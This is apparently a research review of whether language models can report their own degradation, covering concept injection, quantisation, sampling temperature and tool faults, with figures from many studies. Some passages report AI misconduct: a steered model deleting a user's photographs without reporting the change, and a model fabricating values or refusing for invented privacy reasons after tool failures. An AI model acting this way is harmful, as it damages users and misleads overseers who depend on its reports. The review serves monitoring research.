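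*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 compression methods on three models with eight to nine billion weights. Even mildly compressed models gave wrong answers to 22% to 35% of the factual questions that the original models had answered correctly. The median confidence in these new mistakes stayed at about 0.4 to 0.6 under mild to moderate compression.

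Confidence fell sharply only in some of the most severe cases, after accuracy had already collapsed. With two methods of 2-bit quantisation, confidence dropped to nearly zero. With a third, OmniQuant, it stayed at about 0.4 even though one of the models answered fewer than 2% of the questions correctly. The researchers had rescaled the confidence values using questions with known answers, so an operator reading the raw probabilities might see a different pattern.

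Calibration error can fall even as a model fails. Suppose a model answers 26% of difficult questions correctly with an average confidence of 36%. After severe compression, it answers 2% correctly with an average confidence of 3%. If all answers fall into one group, the calibration error drops from 0.10 to 0.01. Engineers who monitored only calibration error could mistake this failure for progress. Wu and colleagues found that the largest improvements in calibration error occurred in collapsed models.

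A model's confidence can remain useful for ranking its answers after quantisation. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, asked one Llama model the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16-bit precision and at roughly 5 bits. Across four subject areas, the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was between 0.64 and 0.68 at 16 bits and between 0.62 and 0.71 after quantisation. The order of the four areas stayed the same, but it changed completely under a different measure that adjusts for how well the model performs in each area. The matching AUROC order is modest evidence because it comes from one model and four areas, but it is consistent with a quantised model ranking its answers about as well as before.

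Suppose a fault lowers an agent's success rate on two jobs but leaves its success forecasts unchanged. The forecasts could still help the engineers assign tasks, but they would not reveal the fault.

| Condition | Job | Forecast | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Rename archived files | 95% | 90% |
| Sound | Migrate the orders | 75% | 60% |
| Degraded | Rename archived files | 95% | 70% |
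| Degraded | Migrate the orders | 75% | 20% |

The forecasts correctly show that the agent is more likely to succeed at renaming files than at migrations, whether it is sound or degraded. But they are the same in both conditions, so their AUROC for detecting the fault is 0.5. The correction for optimism also stops working. Engineers who have learned to subtract 15 points from migration forecasts would expect the degraded agent to have a 60% chance of success, when it has a 20% chance.

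Real forecasts may change somewhat, but often nothing makes them fall by the right amount. When Anthropic's servers sometimes dropped the most probable token, nothing in the model's context described the fault. The forecast could have changed only if the fault affected the computation that produced it, and it might then have risen rather than fallen. Whether a model can detect such a fault when asked directly, for example by naming its own quantisation, is a separate question. An agent can more easily account for a missing password, because if it tries to log in before making its forecast, the error message will be in its context.

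The engineers could still learn something about the agent's condition by asking it every day to forecast its success on the same twenty old jobs. A sudden rise or fall in the forecasts would suggest that something had changed, though not that the agent had become worse.

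## Can a model report a change made inside it?

Engineers who ask a model about its condition have no known answer to check its reply against. Researchers avoid this problem by altering a model themselves, so they know exactly what changed and when. They can also repeat the test without the change.

### A trial with a known answer

The most common method is concept injection. A researcher adds a pattern that represents a chosen concept to the model's activations, then tests whether the model reports the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) used this method to test nine Claude models.

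A language model processes text in layers. It keeps a long list of numbers for every token, and each layer reads the list and adds to it. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the list at one layer just before the reply, and subtracted the average list for other words.

Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but suppose there were only three. If the list for bread is (3, 1, 4) and the average for other words is (1, 1, 2), the pattern is the difference, (2, 0, 2). To inject it at strength 2, the software doubles the pattern and adds it to the model's current list, so (1, 2, 0) becomes (5, 2, 4). Later layers then work from the altered numbers, although the text in the context is unchanged.

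The trial begins with a prompt explaining that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model and will do so half the time. The researcher then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. The software adds the pattern from just before this question until the end of the reply. Another model reads the reply and judges whether it reports a detection and names the right concept. Lindsey counts a success only if the model reports a detection before mentioning the concept, because a model that has already written about bread, for example, could infer from its own words that a thought was injected.

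A sham trial uses the same prompt and question, but the software adds nothing. The right answer is then "no", so any reported detection is a false alarm.

### What the Claude models reported

In trials using 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time. None of the nine production models gave a false alarm in 100 trials with no injection, so by the rule of three the true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. A "yes" from Opus 4.1 in this test was therefore strong evidence of an injection, but a "no" was only weak evidence that there had been none.

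The 20% applies only to the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and the best strengths. At much higher strengths, the replies became incoherent. Abstract words such as "justice" and "betrayal" worked better than others. Random patterns, which stand for no concept, had to be much larger before the model detected any of them, and even then it succeeded in only 9 of 100 trials. Lindsey could search for the best layer and strength, but a real fault could occur anywhere in the model.

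The wording of the question also mattered. Lindsey tried asking "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without mentioning injection, which is closer to what the online shop's engineers would ask. Opus 4.1 answered "yes" in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% of trials without one. If 5% of agents had been altered this way, a "yes" would raise the chance that a given agent had been altered to only about 10%.

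Another experiment shows that an internal change can make a report less accurate. Lindsey asked the model for the first word that came to mind, forced it to reply with an unrelated word such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident, correctly. When Lindsey injected the pattern for "bread" before the forced reply, the model often accepted the word as its own and sometimes invented a reason for it.

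### The push towards "yes"

An injection might simply make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same patterns before unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) got a different result with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers first seemed to find that the model detected injections very well, with up to 97.3% accuracy after correcting for its usual preference for "no". They then made the same injections while asking control questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. A model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. In the most successful setting, the injection raised the logit of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 on the detection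 question and 3.22 on the control questions. The two increases were almost identical in all 40 combinations of layer and strength, so the apparent detection was entirely a general shift toward "yes".

Counting answers can hide a general shift toward "yes". Suppose the score for "yes" starts 8 points below the score for "no" when the model is asked whether the Earth is flat, and 2 points below when it is asked whether it detects an injection. An injection that adds 4 points to the "yes" score on both questions raises the probability of "yes" from 0.03% to 1.8% on the first and from 12% to 88% on the second. The model would still almost never call the Earth flat, but it would usually report an injection.

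The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* uses this argument against Lindsey's control and compares the raw scores of 14 open models. On average, injection moved answers to the detection question no further towards "yes" than it moved answers to factual questions, though individual models differed greatly in both directions. Injection also often pushed confident "yes" answers towards "no", which suggests that it makes models less certain rather than more agreeable. The models were about as likely to report a thought about oceans when the injected pattern stood for something unrelated, such as masquerades, as when it stood for oceans.

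This explanation doesn't fit all the evidence from larger models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested the open models Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Even in trials where these models denied an injection, the odds of "yes" in their middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an injection. On simple factual questions, injection lowered the odds of "yes".

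*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Gemma 3 27B, a pattern and its exact opposite both caused detection in 23.3% of the pairs the researchers built from easily detected concepts. This couldn't happen if detection were only a push along one "yes" direction. A general shift toward "yes" explains the result in Llama 8B, but probably only part of it in the larger models.

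Hahami and colleagues also designed two tasks that a model can't pass by favouring "yes". Llama correctly identified which of ten sentences contained an injection up to 88% of the time, against 10% for guessing, and which of two injections was stronger up to 83% of the time. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came after roughly the first third of the layers. In both tasks, the model is told that something has changed and only has to say where or how much, so success doesn't show that it could report a change it hadn't been told about.

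### What the models detect

Lederman and Mahowald tried 821 concepts and found that a model can often detect an injection without identifying the injected concept. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies, but it named the right concept in no more than 13.9% at any layer. Of Qwen's wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Neither model gave a false alarm, although there were only 30 sham trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

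Lederman and Mahowald also asked absurd questions during injection. In one of the better settings, Qwen reported 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than either, so it did detect some of them. But at many other layers, it was just as likely to report that a different model had received an injection as that it had received one itself.

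Models rarely name the change correctly, but this is only a weak objection to using their self-reports at a handover, because a warning can be useful without identifying the fault. The engineers could treat a reported problem as a reason to test the agent, but they should ignore its explanation, which may be a wrong guess like "apple".

A model might also be reacting to anything strange in its activations or text. In some trials, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (*Can LLMs Introspect?*, 2026) didn't change the activations but added text telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept. When the only choices were an internal change or no change, Llama 3.1 70B often classed these trials as internal changes. When altered text was added as a third choice, it performed near chance. Gemma 3 27B couldn't distinguish the two kinds of change either, and Qwen2.5 72B rarely reported any change.

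A warning about strange text may be valid, since a corrupted instruction can also ruin a migration. But engineers can read the instructions themselves or compare a hash, so a self-report is more valuable if it reveals something that isn't in the text.

Singh and colleagues argue that even correctly reporting an internal change wouldn't prove that a model introspects in a strong sense. A model also uses its activations when it labels a film review as positive, and nobody concludes that it is examining itself. They would require evidence of a separate process that examines the model's own computation, which the model's answers alone can't provide.

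### Why a signal may not reach the answer

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a model can deny a change that is detectable in its activations. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed a scripted first exchange. They removed the concept before asking about the injection, so the model could detect it only through results stored while processing that exchange.

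With a plain prompt, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier activations, the probability rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one.

They also used the logit lens, a method that converts the numbers in intermediate layers into token probabilities. In some conditions, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100% near layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last few layers. In a forum post about the study, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues suggest that Lindsey's 20% figure may therefore understate the signal inside Claude.

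The effect of the prompt is hard to predict. The best results, with 84% accuracy averaged over altered and sham trials, came from a vague question preceded by meaningless filler text. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. The Qwen model did about equally well when the prompt wrongly stated that the researchers had changed its weights. An operator would therefore have to test prompts on the same model with known changes, rather than choose one by reasoning alone.

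Macar and colleagues traced part of the mechanism in Gemma. Some internal features, which they call evidence carriers, respond to an injected pattern. Others, called gates, promote the answer "no" by default. When the evidence carriers are active enough, they suppress the gates, and the model can report a detection. Naming the injected concept depends mostly on different, later components. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division in three model families. One small group of components influences whether the model reports a change, and another helps select the position it reports.

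Training after the initial text-prediction stage affects how well a model reports changes made inside it by default. Macar and colleagues compared public versions of OLMo 3.1 32B from successive stages of training. The earliest version gave many false alarms and couldn't distinguish altered trials from sham ones. Training on example answers didn't help. The model detected changes moderately well, with almost no false alarms, only after developers trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

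The researchers also removed a pattern in Gemma's activations that is associated with refusing requests. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Some of the gain may have come from the model answering "yes" more readily rather than detecting changes better. In the earlier example of 1,000 handovers with 50 degraded agents, these rates would give about 32 correct warnings and 69 false ones.

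Developers can also train models to detect these changes. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven open models to report injected concepts and tested them on 121 concepts that weren't in the training data. Training raised the detection rate of the best model, Qwen2.5 32B, from 7.9% to 95.5%, and the trained model named 71.2% of the concepts. None of the models gave a false alarm on unaltered inputs, though the two weakest detected only 43% and 50% of the injections.

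This training taught the model to detect only a narrow range of patterns. When the researchers calculated patterns by other methods, the detection rate stayed high only if the new patterns pointed in nearly the same direction as the ones used in training. The rate was 0% for random directions.

The training also damaged some models. Gemma 2 9B's score on a set of school arithmetic problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. A weaker version of the training, after which the model still detected every injection, left the score at 33.2%. In all five models that the researchers tested for this, training also made it easier for injected patterns to steer the model towards a wrong answer, even though it had learned to detect them. A developer who trained a model to detect injections would need to repeat its ordinary evaluations.

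### Ferrara's test of eight models

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, August 2026) reports the strongest negative result so far. It covers more than 78,000 measurements of eight open models from seven developers, with between 0.5 and 15 billion weights each.

Ferrara's software gave each model questions from 12 ordinary benchmarks and altered its activations while it processed them. The software could set some activations to zero, scale them, add noise or replace them. It then prompted the model to report whether the computation had changed and how confident it was. It compared the answers with those from sham trials and from trials with random disturbances. An unaltered copy of the model answered similar questions using only the visible text.

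For the main result, Ferrara compared 11,216 altered trials with matching sham trials, using Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The AUROC was about 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing. A statistical test put the true advantage over guessing below 0.0015. This rules out any effect large enough to be useful under these conditions, which failing to find a significant difference would not do. Counting unreadable replies as "no change" would have made the result slightly worse than guessing.

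Both models performed at chance, but in opposite ways. In a smaller comparison, Qwen answered "no change" in every readable reply, whether or not it had been altered. Mistral reported a change in 94.9% of altered trials, but also in 89.5% of sham trials.

Ferrara then checked whether the models contained any information about the alteration to report. The check used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read one property from a model's activations. At the altered layer, the probes detected the alteration with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral, compared with 50% for guessing. At later layers in both models, they made no errors on 48 test cases. The information was therefore still present shortly before the model answered.

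To check that the questions could detect a real ability, Ferrara fine-tuned a copy of Qwen to report this type of alteration. The copy then answered correctly in all 100 altered trials and all 100 sham trials, which used patterns it hadn't seen in training. Neither a missing signal nor an insensitive test therefore explains the original model's failure.

Qwen answered "no change" in all 94 altered and 96 sham trials in this comparison, but its average stated confidence was lower after an alteration (62%) than without one (86%). Using low confidence to detect alterations gives an AUROC of 0.647. Ferrara chose this model as the best of eight without correcting for the eight comparisons, and found at most a weak version of the effect in one other model. An operator should confirm such a signal on new trials before using it.

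Failures to follow the answer format were also a weak sign of an alteration. In a broader test of three models, 14.4% of replies were unreadable after an alteration, compared with 11.1% in sham trials. Software can count these failures without asking the model about its condition.

Six of the eight models, all except Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral, contributed only 10 to 88 pairs of trials each, too few to rule out a modest ability. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results also suggest that a different prompt might have revealed more. The largest model tested had about 15 billion weights, so the study doesn't contradict the results from Claude Opus 4.1 or from open models with more than 200 billion. Nobody appears to have published a similar test of the leading companies' 2026 models, so it is unknown whether they do better.

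### Two follow-ups from November 2026

In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) extended the test to a 32-billion-weight Qwen model and a change that affects behaviour. Earlier researchers had found a pattern in open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other negative feelings. Ferrara injected this pattern while models answered neutral questions, then asked whether anything had changed, offering pain as one of five possible answers. The experiment tests only whether a model reports the pattern, not whether it feels anything.

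The study tests whether the model's report of a change draws on its internal state or only on the text it wrote while altered. The model first writes an answer with the pattern active. It then rereads the conversation twice, once with the pattern restored and once without it, and answers the question about the change each time. If it recognises the change equally often in both cases, the pattern gave it no information beyond what was in the text.

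Restoring the pattern added almost nothing. In 106 of 108 combinations of model, wording, emotion and strength, the version with the restored pattern was never the only one to name the right emotion. The 32-billion-weight model never named the injected pain in 2,880 trials. Keeping the pattern active during the question didn't help much either. At about the strength the earlier researchers had used, models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials. A linear probe could distinguish pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy.

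The same pattern strongly affected the model's behaviour. Ferrara let the 32-billion-weight model choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain pattern and in 16% to 29% with a sadness pattern. An external probe that gave the model this choice would have revealed a dangerous change that the model didn't report.

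In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) got much better reports from the released base model of OLMo 3 32B, which had not been trained as an assistant. The model read nine sentences and had to identify the one whose internal representation the researchers had altered. It was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 99.1% for a linear probe and 11.1% for guessing. Macar and colleagues found that an OLMo base model couldn't tell altered trials from sham ones, but choosing among nine sentences doesn't require a model to decide whether anything has changed.

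The high score also came from a setting that the researchers selected because it gave the best answers. They injected a pattern four times as large as typical activations at the first layer. When they moved an injection of the same relative size to layer 6, accuracy fell to 37.7%.

Their results also change how to read Ferrara's linear probes. A probe could locate the altered sentence 37.2% of the time even in an untrained network with random weights. That network had learned nothing, so a readable trace in the activations means that someone with access to them could build a detector, not that the model "knows" about the change and is failing to mention it. The vendor could build a detector for its own model, but the shop can't.

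### When a report would be useful

A self-report can help with a handover even if it isn't true introspection. *Introspection or entropy?* gives the example of a thermometer, whose reading depends on its internal state although it isn't aware of that state. To be useful to the shop, the report should at least tell the engineers more than an outside reader could learn from the agent's output.

The table applies the earlier formula for a yes-or-no check to some of these results. The percentages for Pearson-Vogel and colleagues are average probabilities of "yes".

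| Model and condition | Study | "Changed" in altered trials | "Changed" in sham trials | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, also naming the concept | Lindsey | About 20% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, asked about "anything unusual" | Lindsey | 42% | 20% | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, plain prompt | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with explanatory document | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | 39.9% | 0.8% | 0.70 |
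| Gemma 3 27B | Macar and colleagues | 10.8% | 0% | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal pattern removed | Macar and colleagues | 63.8% | 7.3% | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, trained to detect injections | Rivera and Africa | 95.5% | 0% | 0.98 |
| Mistral-7B | Ferrara | 94.9% | 89.5% | 0.53 |

In most of these experiments, the text before the answer was identical in altered and sham trials, so an outside reader could only have guessed which trials were altered. The better results in the table therefore meet the standard for injected concepts. The standard is harder to meet for real faults, because they often change the output as well. When Claude put Thai characters into English answers in 2025, any reader could see that something was wrong, so a report from Claude that something was wrong would have added little.

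Suppose the engineers have 100 sessions with known faults and 100 without faults. The agent reports trouble in 40 of the faulty sessions, and a second model that reads only the output flags 60. If the second model flagged all 40 of the sessions the agent reported, the self-report catches no additional faulty sessions. If the second model missed 15 of them, using both raises the detection rate from 60% to 75%. The engineers would also have to count any extra false alarms.

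The result of the comparison depends on how good the reader is. Ferrara's August study defines the standard as the best performance among three readers: another copy of the same model, a stronger model, and a classifier trained on examples of altered output. Its main results use only the first, which is probably the weakest. A self-report that does no better than this reader fails the standard, but one that does better would still need to be compared with the other two. Singh and colleagues cite a related standard, under which a self-report must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same resources.

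For the shop, the outside reader could be a strong model from a different provider, so that a fault on the agent's servers wouldn't affect both. It could read the 20 rehearsal tasks that the agent completes at nine. A reliable self-report would be most valuable when the agent has produced no output, because the reader then has nothing to work with. In Ferrara's August study, the main questions came at that point, before the model had written any answer to its task, and the replies were no better than guessing.

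## Can a model report real degradation?

Concept injection, like the disturbances Ferrara used, lasts for a question or an answer, and then the researcher switches it off. A fault in a deployed model may be present from the start of a session and last until somebody repairs it. The model then has no sound earlier state in that session to compare with.

Quantisation is a useful test case for lasting faults because it changes the weights for as long as the host uses them, and researchers know which copies they have quantised.

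### Asking models whether they are quantised

In *Building Self-Awareness of LLMs Over Weight Quantization*, Poon and Xu (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and models from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families about their own compression. They report that many models identified their state accurately, especially after seeing reference examples.

In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) object that the examples leaked the labels and that Poon and Xu set no chance baseline. Either problem could let a model score highly without any self-knowledge. If the examples shown to a 4-bit model all carry the label "4-bit", the model can repeat that label. If four out of five tested models are quantised, a model that always answers "quantised" is right 80% of the time.

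Izawa and colleagues ran a more careful test on four models with 8 to 32 billion weights: Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-32B. They compared each 16-bit original with 8-bit and 4-bit copies made by three methods. The simplest, round-to-nearest, moves every weight to the closest value the lower precision allows. GPTQ also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for rounding errors, and AWQ protects the weights that matter most on a sample of text.

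The researchers asked each copy whether anything inside it had been modified, whether its weights were quantised, and whether those weights had 16, 8 or 4 bits. Each question came in 240 versions, built from ten introductions, four instructions and six answer formats or option orders. This kept a preference for option A, for example, from being mistaken for knowledge. The prompts included no examples to copy from, and the models answered without extended reasoning.

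No model reported its state reliably. The 8-bit copies answered much like the originals. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B said more often that it was quantised, but the answers from Llama and Qwen3-32B hardly changed, and results varied widely between quantisation methods.

The researchers then let each copy see one of its own answers to an ordinary question before asking again, but this produced no consistent improvement. The idea comes from anosognosia, a neurological condition in which patients don't recognise their own impairments, though some become aware of a paralysed limb after watching themselves on video.

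Many of these copies had little damage to report. On a set of difficult exam questions, GPTQ at 8 bits changed scores by at most 0.2 percentage points, which an operator doesn't need to know about. A few copies were badly damaged. Gemma's score fell from 65.2% to 39.7% with 4-bit AWQ, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 69.1% to 25.8% with 4-bit round-to-nearest quantization.

Izawa and colleagues attribute the scattered answers at 4 bits to severe damage rather than awareness of it, but that explanation doesn't fit every model. Qwen3-8B reported quantisation more often but had lost only 1.3 points on average. Qwen3-32B's average answers stayed about the same even though one of its copies had collapsed. In either case, an engineer couldn't have used the answers to find the damaged copies.

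### Evidence in the text and in the activations

To test whether the models had any evidence they could use, the researchers trained linear probes to classify copies as 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

The first set of probes was trained on the original model's activations as it read its own answers and those of its GPTQ-quantized copies. Accuracy stayed just under 40%. On Gemma's text, the best probe recognised 47.6% of the 4-bit answers but couldn't separate 8-bit answers from 16-bit ones.

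For the second set, they gave all the copies identical prompts and used each copy's own activations. Accuracy was at chance before the first quantised layer and close to 100% immediately after it. It fell in the last third of the layers but stayed above 80%. As with Ferrara's disturbances, the copies differed clearly in their activations but not in their answers.

The weak result on text is based on answers from copies that still worked well, because GPTQ was the gentlest of the three methods on the larger models. Text from the collapsed Qwen3-32B copy would probably have been much easier to recognise.

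### Recognising damaged text by comparison

Izawa and colleagues next trained the 16-bit originals to recognise text from their quantised copies. Some training examples contained one answer, and the model had to state the precision at which that answer was generated. Others contained two or three answers to the same question, and the model had to pick the one generated at a given precision.

| Answers shown together | Accuracy from guessing | Accuracy after training |
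|---|---|---|
| One | 33% | 35% to 39% |
| Two | 50% | 58% to 64% |
| Three | 33% | 61% to 63% |

When shown three answers side by side, the models picked out the 4-bit one more than 85% of the time, but they were right less than half the time when asked for the 8-bit or 16-bit one. A model that finds the 4-bit answer in 85% of cases and otherwise guesses between the remaining two should have an overall accuracy of (85 + 50 + 50) / 3, or about 62%, which matches the table. Training barely helped when a model saw only one answer.

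This makes sense if mild damage only slightly worsens an answer. A clumsy paragraph might come from a damaged model or from an undamaged one answering a hard question, and a second answer to the same question helps show which.

The online shop's engineers could save the agent's answers from last week and have another model judge them against tonight's. But the judge would have only two answers to each question, one old and one new, and accuracy with two answers was much lower. The figure in the table includes pairs of 8-bit and 16-bit answers, which the models could hardly tell apart, so pairs with a 4-bit answer must have been somewhat easier. If the judge were right in 65% of such pairs, the engineers would need about 67 pairs, by the earlier sample-size formula, for a false-alarm rate of 5% and a hit rate of 80%. The judge would also need special training, so the statistical tests of short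 answers are a more practical way to find a change.

The researchers had removed repetitive and otherwise broken answers before training, so their results concern only subtle damage.

### A model trained to report its precision

Because the activations differed clearly, Izawa and colleagues tried to train the models to report the difference. They used an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can train without changing the model's own weights.

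They first took a 16-bit model and its 8-bit and 4-bit GPTQ copies, and attached the same adapter to all three. They then gave all three the same text, an ordinary question with an answer written by the 16-bit model, followed by a question such as "What is your weight bit-width?" The correct reply was different for each copy. Training adjusted the adapter to reduce the average error:

error = −(1/3) × [log P₁₆("16-bit") + log P₈("8-bit") + log P₄("4-bit")]

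P₁₆("16-bit") is the probability that the 16-bit model gives to the correct reply, and the other two terms are defined the same way. The text and the adapter are identical for all three copies, so only differences in the copies' computation can lead to different replies. Without such differences, all three copies would give the same probabilities, and the adapter could do no better than give each reply a probability of one third.

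The researchers checked this by training an adapter on three identical 16-bit models with three different labels. Accuracy never rose above chance. When they used the real copies, which did differ, accuracy passed 90% within 600 training steps and eventually reached 100%, including on 20 wordings of the question not used in training.

The adapter failed when the researchers moved it to copies made by other methods. Copies quantised to 8 bits with AWQ or round-to-nearest all output "16-bit". Accuracy also fell sharply on GPTQ copies with a different group size, which is the number of weights that share a scaling factor. The training copies used groups of 128, and the reports became unreliable at 64 or 256. Training on both GPTQ and AWQ copies didn't solve the problem.

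The adapter had learned to recognise particular quantised copies, but not quantisation or problems in general. After training, the 8-bit and 4-bit copies more often said they were quantised or abnormal, but so did the 16-bit models, incorrectly. The training also made replies to ordinary questions too short and slightly reduced benchmark scores.

For a readiness check, the wrong answers on unfamiliar copies are worse than no answer, because an engineer who had seen the adapter score 100% would have good reason to believe a "16-bit" answer from an 8-bit AWQ copy. Anthropic could not have trained a model to report the 2025 server faults beforehand, because nobody knew about them. Once engineers understand a fault well enough to produce training examples, they can usually repair it or write a fixed test for it.

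Izawa and colleagues suggest training the model to memorise what its activations look like when unquantised and report any departure. They haven't tested the idea, but it doesn't require a list of possible faults. A vendor could run a fixed prompt many times on a sound model, record the activations and their normal variation, and repeat the prompt before a handover. A large difference would raise an alarm, whatever its cause. Software could make this comparison without asking the model anything, so the check would be a self-diagnostic rather than a self-report.

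Such an alarm, like the statistical tests run from outside, wouldn't show whether the change was harmful. The linear probes separated 8-bit GPTQ copies from the originals almost perfectly, although those copies had lost almost no ability.

Izawa and colleagues also suggest letting models reason about their activations before answering. Their results come from models without reasoning and with at most 32 billion weights, so they don't show whether a leading model of late 2026 could do better.

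### Judging the sampling temperature

Comparing activations on a fixed prompt would miss faults in the software that chooses the next token. When Anthropic's software dropped the most probable token in 2025, the model's activations on the prompt could have been normal. The model could have detected the fault only by reading the tokens the software had already chosen.

The sampling temperature also takes effect only when the software draws a token. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comşa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini model to estimate its own temperature. It usually replied that it had no such setting, and sometimes confused it with body temperature. They then had the model write a sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. They accepted a correct answer as a minimal kind of introspection,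 because the setting had influenced the sentence, which had influenced the answer.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, thought that models reporting their own temperature might only be judging how creative their sentence was. They asked two GPT models and two Gemini models for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or a sentence of any kind, at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting.

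The researchers then compared each model's judgment of its own temperature with the judgments of other models that saw the same prompt and sentence. Neither kind of judgment was more accurate than guessing. The models were no better at judging themselves than at judging each other, even though a model can compute how likely it was to choose each word of its own text, which might give it an advantage.

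These four models are now old, and one short sentence contains little evidence about temperature. The effect of style is still a warning for the shop, because a migration script is plain, factual text. A model that judges its condition by style might report that all is well even if the sampling software is faulty.

### Asking for a number

A rating might contain more information than a yes-or-no answer. The engineers could ask the agent every hour to rate its focus from 0 to 9 and watch for a drop.

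Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, first reported good results with this kind of question. They had small models hold 40 conversations of ten turns each, and after each turn asked the model to rate its happiness, interest, focus or impulsivity. They compared the ratings with linear probes for the same states. They use the names of these states to refer to patterns in the activations and take no position on whether the models feel anything.

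The printed ratings were nearly useless because the models kept giving the same few numbers, but the probabilities they assigned to each possible rating were more informative. Suppose a model gives 60% to the rating 7, 30% to 8 and 10% to 5. Its average rating is 0.6 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.1. If the 30% moves from 8 to 4, the model still prints 7, but the average falls to 5.9. In a Llama model with three billion weights, the correlation between these averages and the probes' readings was 0.40 to 0.76, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Changing the activations along a probe's direction also changed the rating in the expected way.

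Martorell and Bianchi are much more sceptical in a later version of the paper, titled *Don't Ask*. They found that asking the model for a rating changes the state they wanted to measure. The rating mostly follows the state after the question, but an operator wants to know the state before it. Ratings often agreed better with the probe for a different state than with the probe for their own state. The researchers also asked the model to rate the user and "the assistant", which is another name for the model. On focus, the model's rating of itself was more closely related to its rating of the user than to its rating of "the assistant".

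Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, were no better at reporting the state they were in before the question. Martorell and Bianchi cite a comparison in which ratings and probes correlated at most moderately for Anthropic's much larger Claude models, but it used only measurements taken after the question.

Both versions report that a model's activations can influence its ratings. They differ on whether the rating measures the intended state, and the later version's case is stronger because it separates the state before the question from the state after it. All the models in the later version ran at 4-bit precision, which may have affected both the probes and the ratings. Neither version tests ratings of performance, so an hourly focus rating would be untested. The engineers also couldn't calculate the average rating from a service that doesn't provide output probabilities.

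### Reports of broken tools

Agents are in a better position to report a broken tool, because the evidence is often in their context. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested how often they do. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, and the test software introduced one fault partway through. Another model, which did not know whether there had been a fault, judged whether the agent had treated the tool's result as a problem.

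Agents treated explicit tool errors, such as a timeout or a missing tool, as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but did so for plausible but wrong values in 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without an introduced fault. For a yes-or-no check, these rates give an AUROC of 0.82 for explicit errors and 0.66 for wrong values. The true AUROCs may be somewhat higher because the test environments sometimes produced real errors of their own, so some of the reports in trials without an introduced fault were correct.

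Some of the wrong values may have been impossible to recognise. The software changed numbers by 20% to 60% or removed an item from a list, and an agent that sees 140 orders instead of 200 may have no reason to doubt the number. The reasoning versions of the models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary versions, though they changed their plans more often. An instruction to check every result made no difference.

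Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied tool outputs that were plainly unusable. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance, and made the tool fail every time. They counted an answer as dishonest if the model gave an unsupported value without a warning, or refused for an invented reason such as a privacy policy. The table gives the results with a typical operator's prompt.

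| What the tool returned | Status the tool reported | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Server error or timeout | Error | 0% |
| A redacted value | Success | 45.3% |
| Corrupted characters | Success | 23.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable data | Success | 18.6% |
| A response without the needed field | Success | 14.0% |
| No data | Success | 8.1% |
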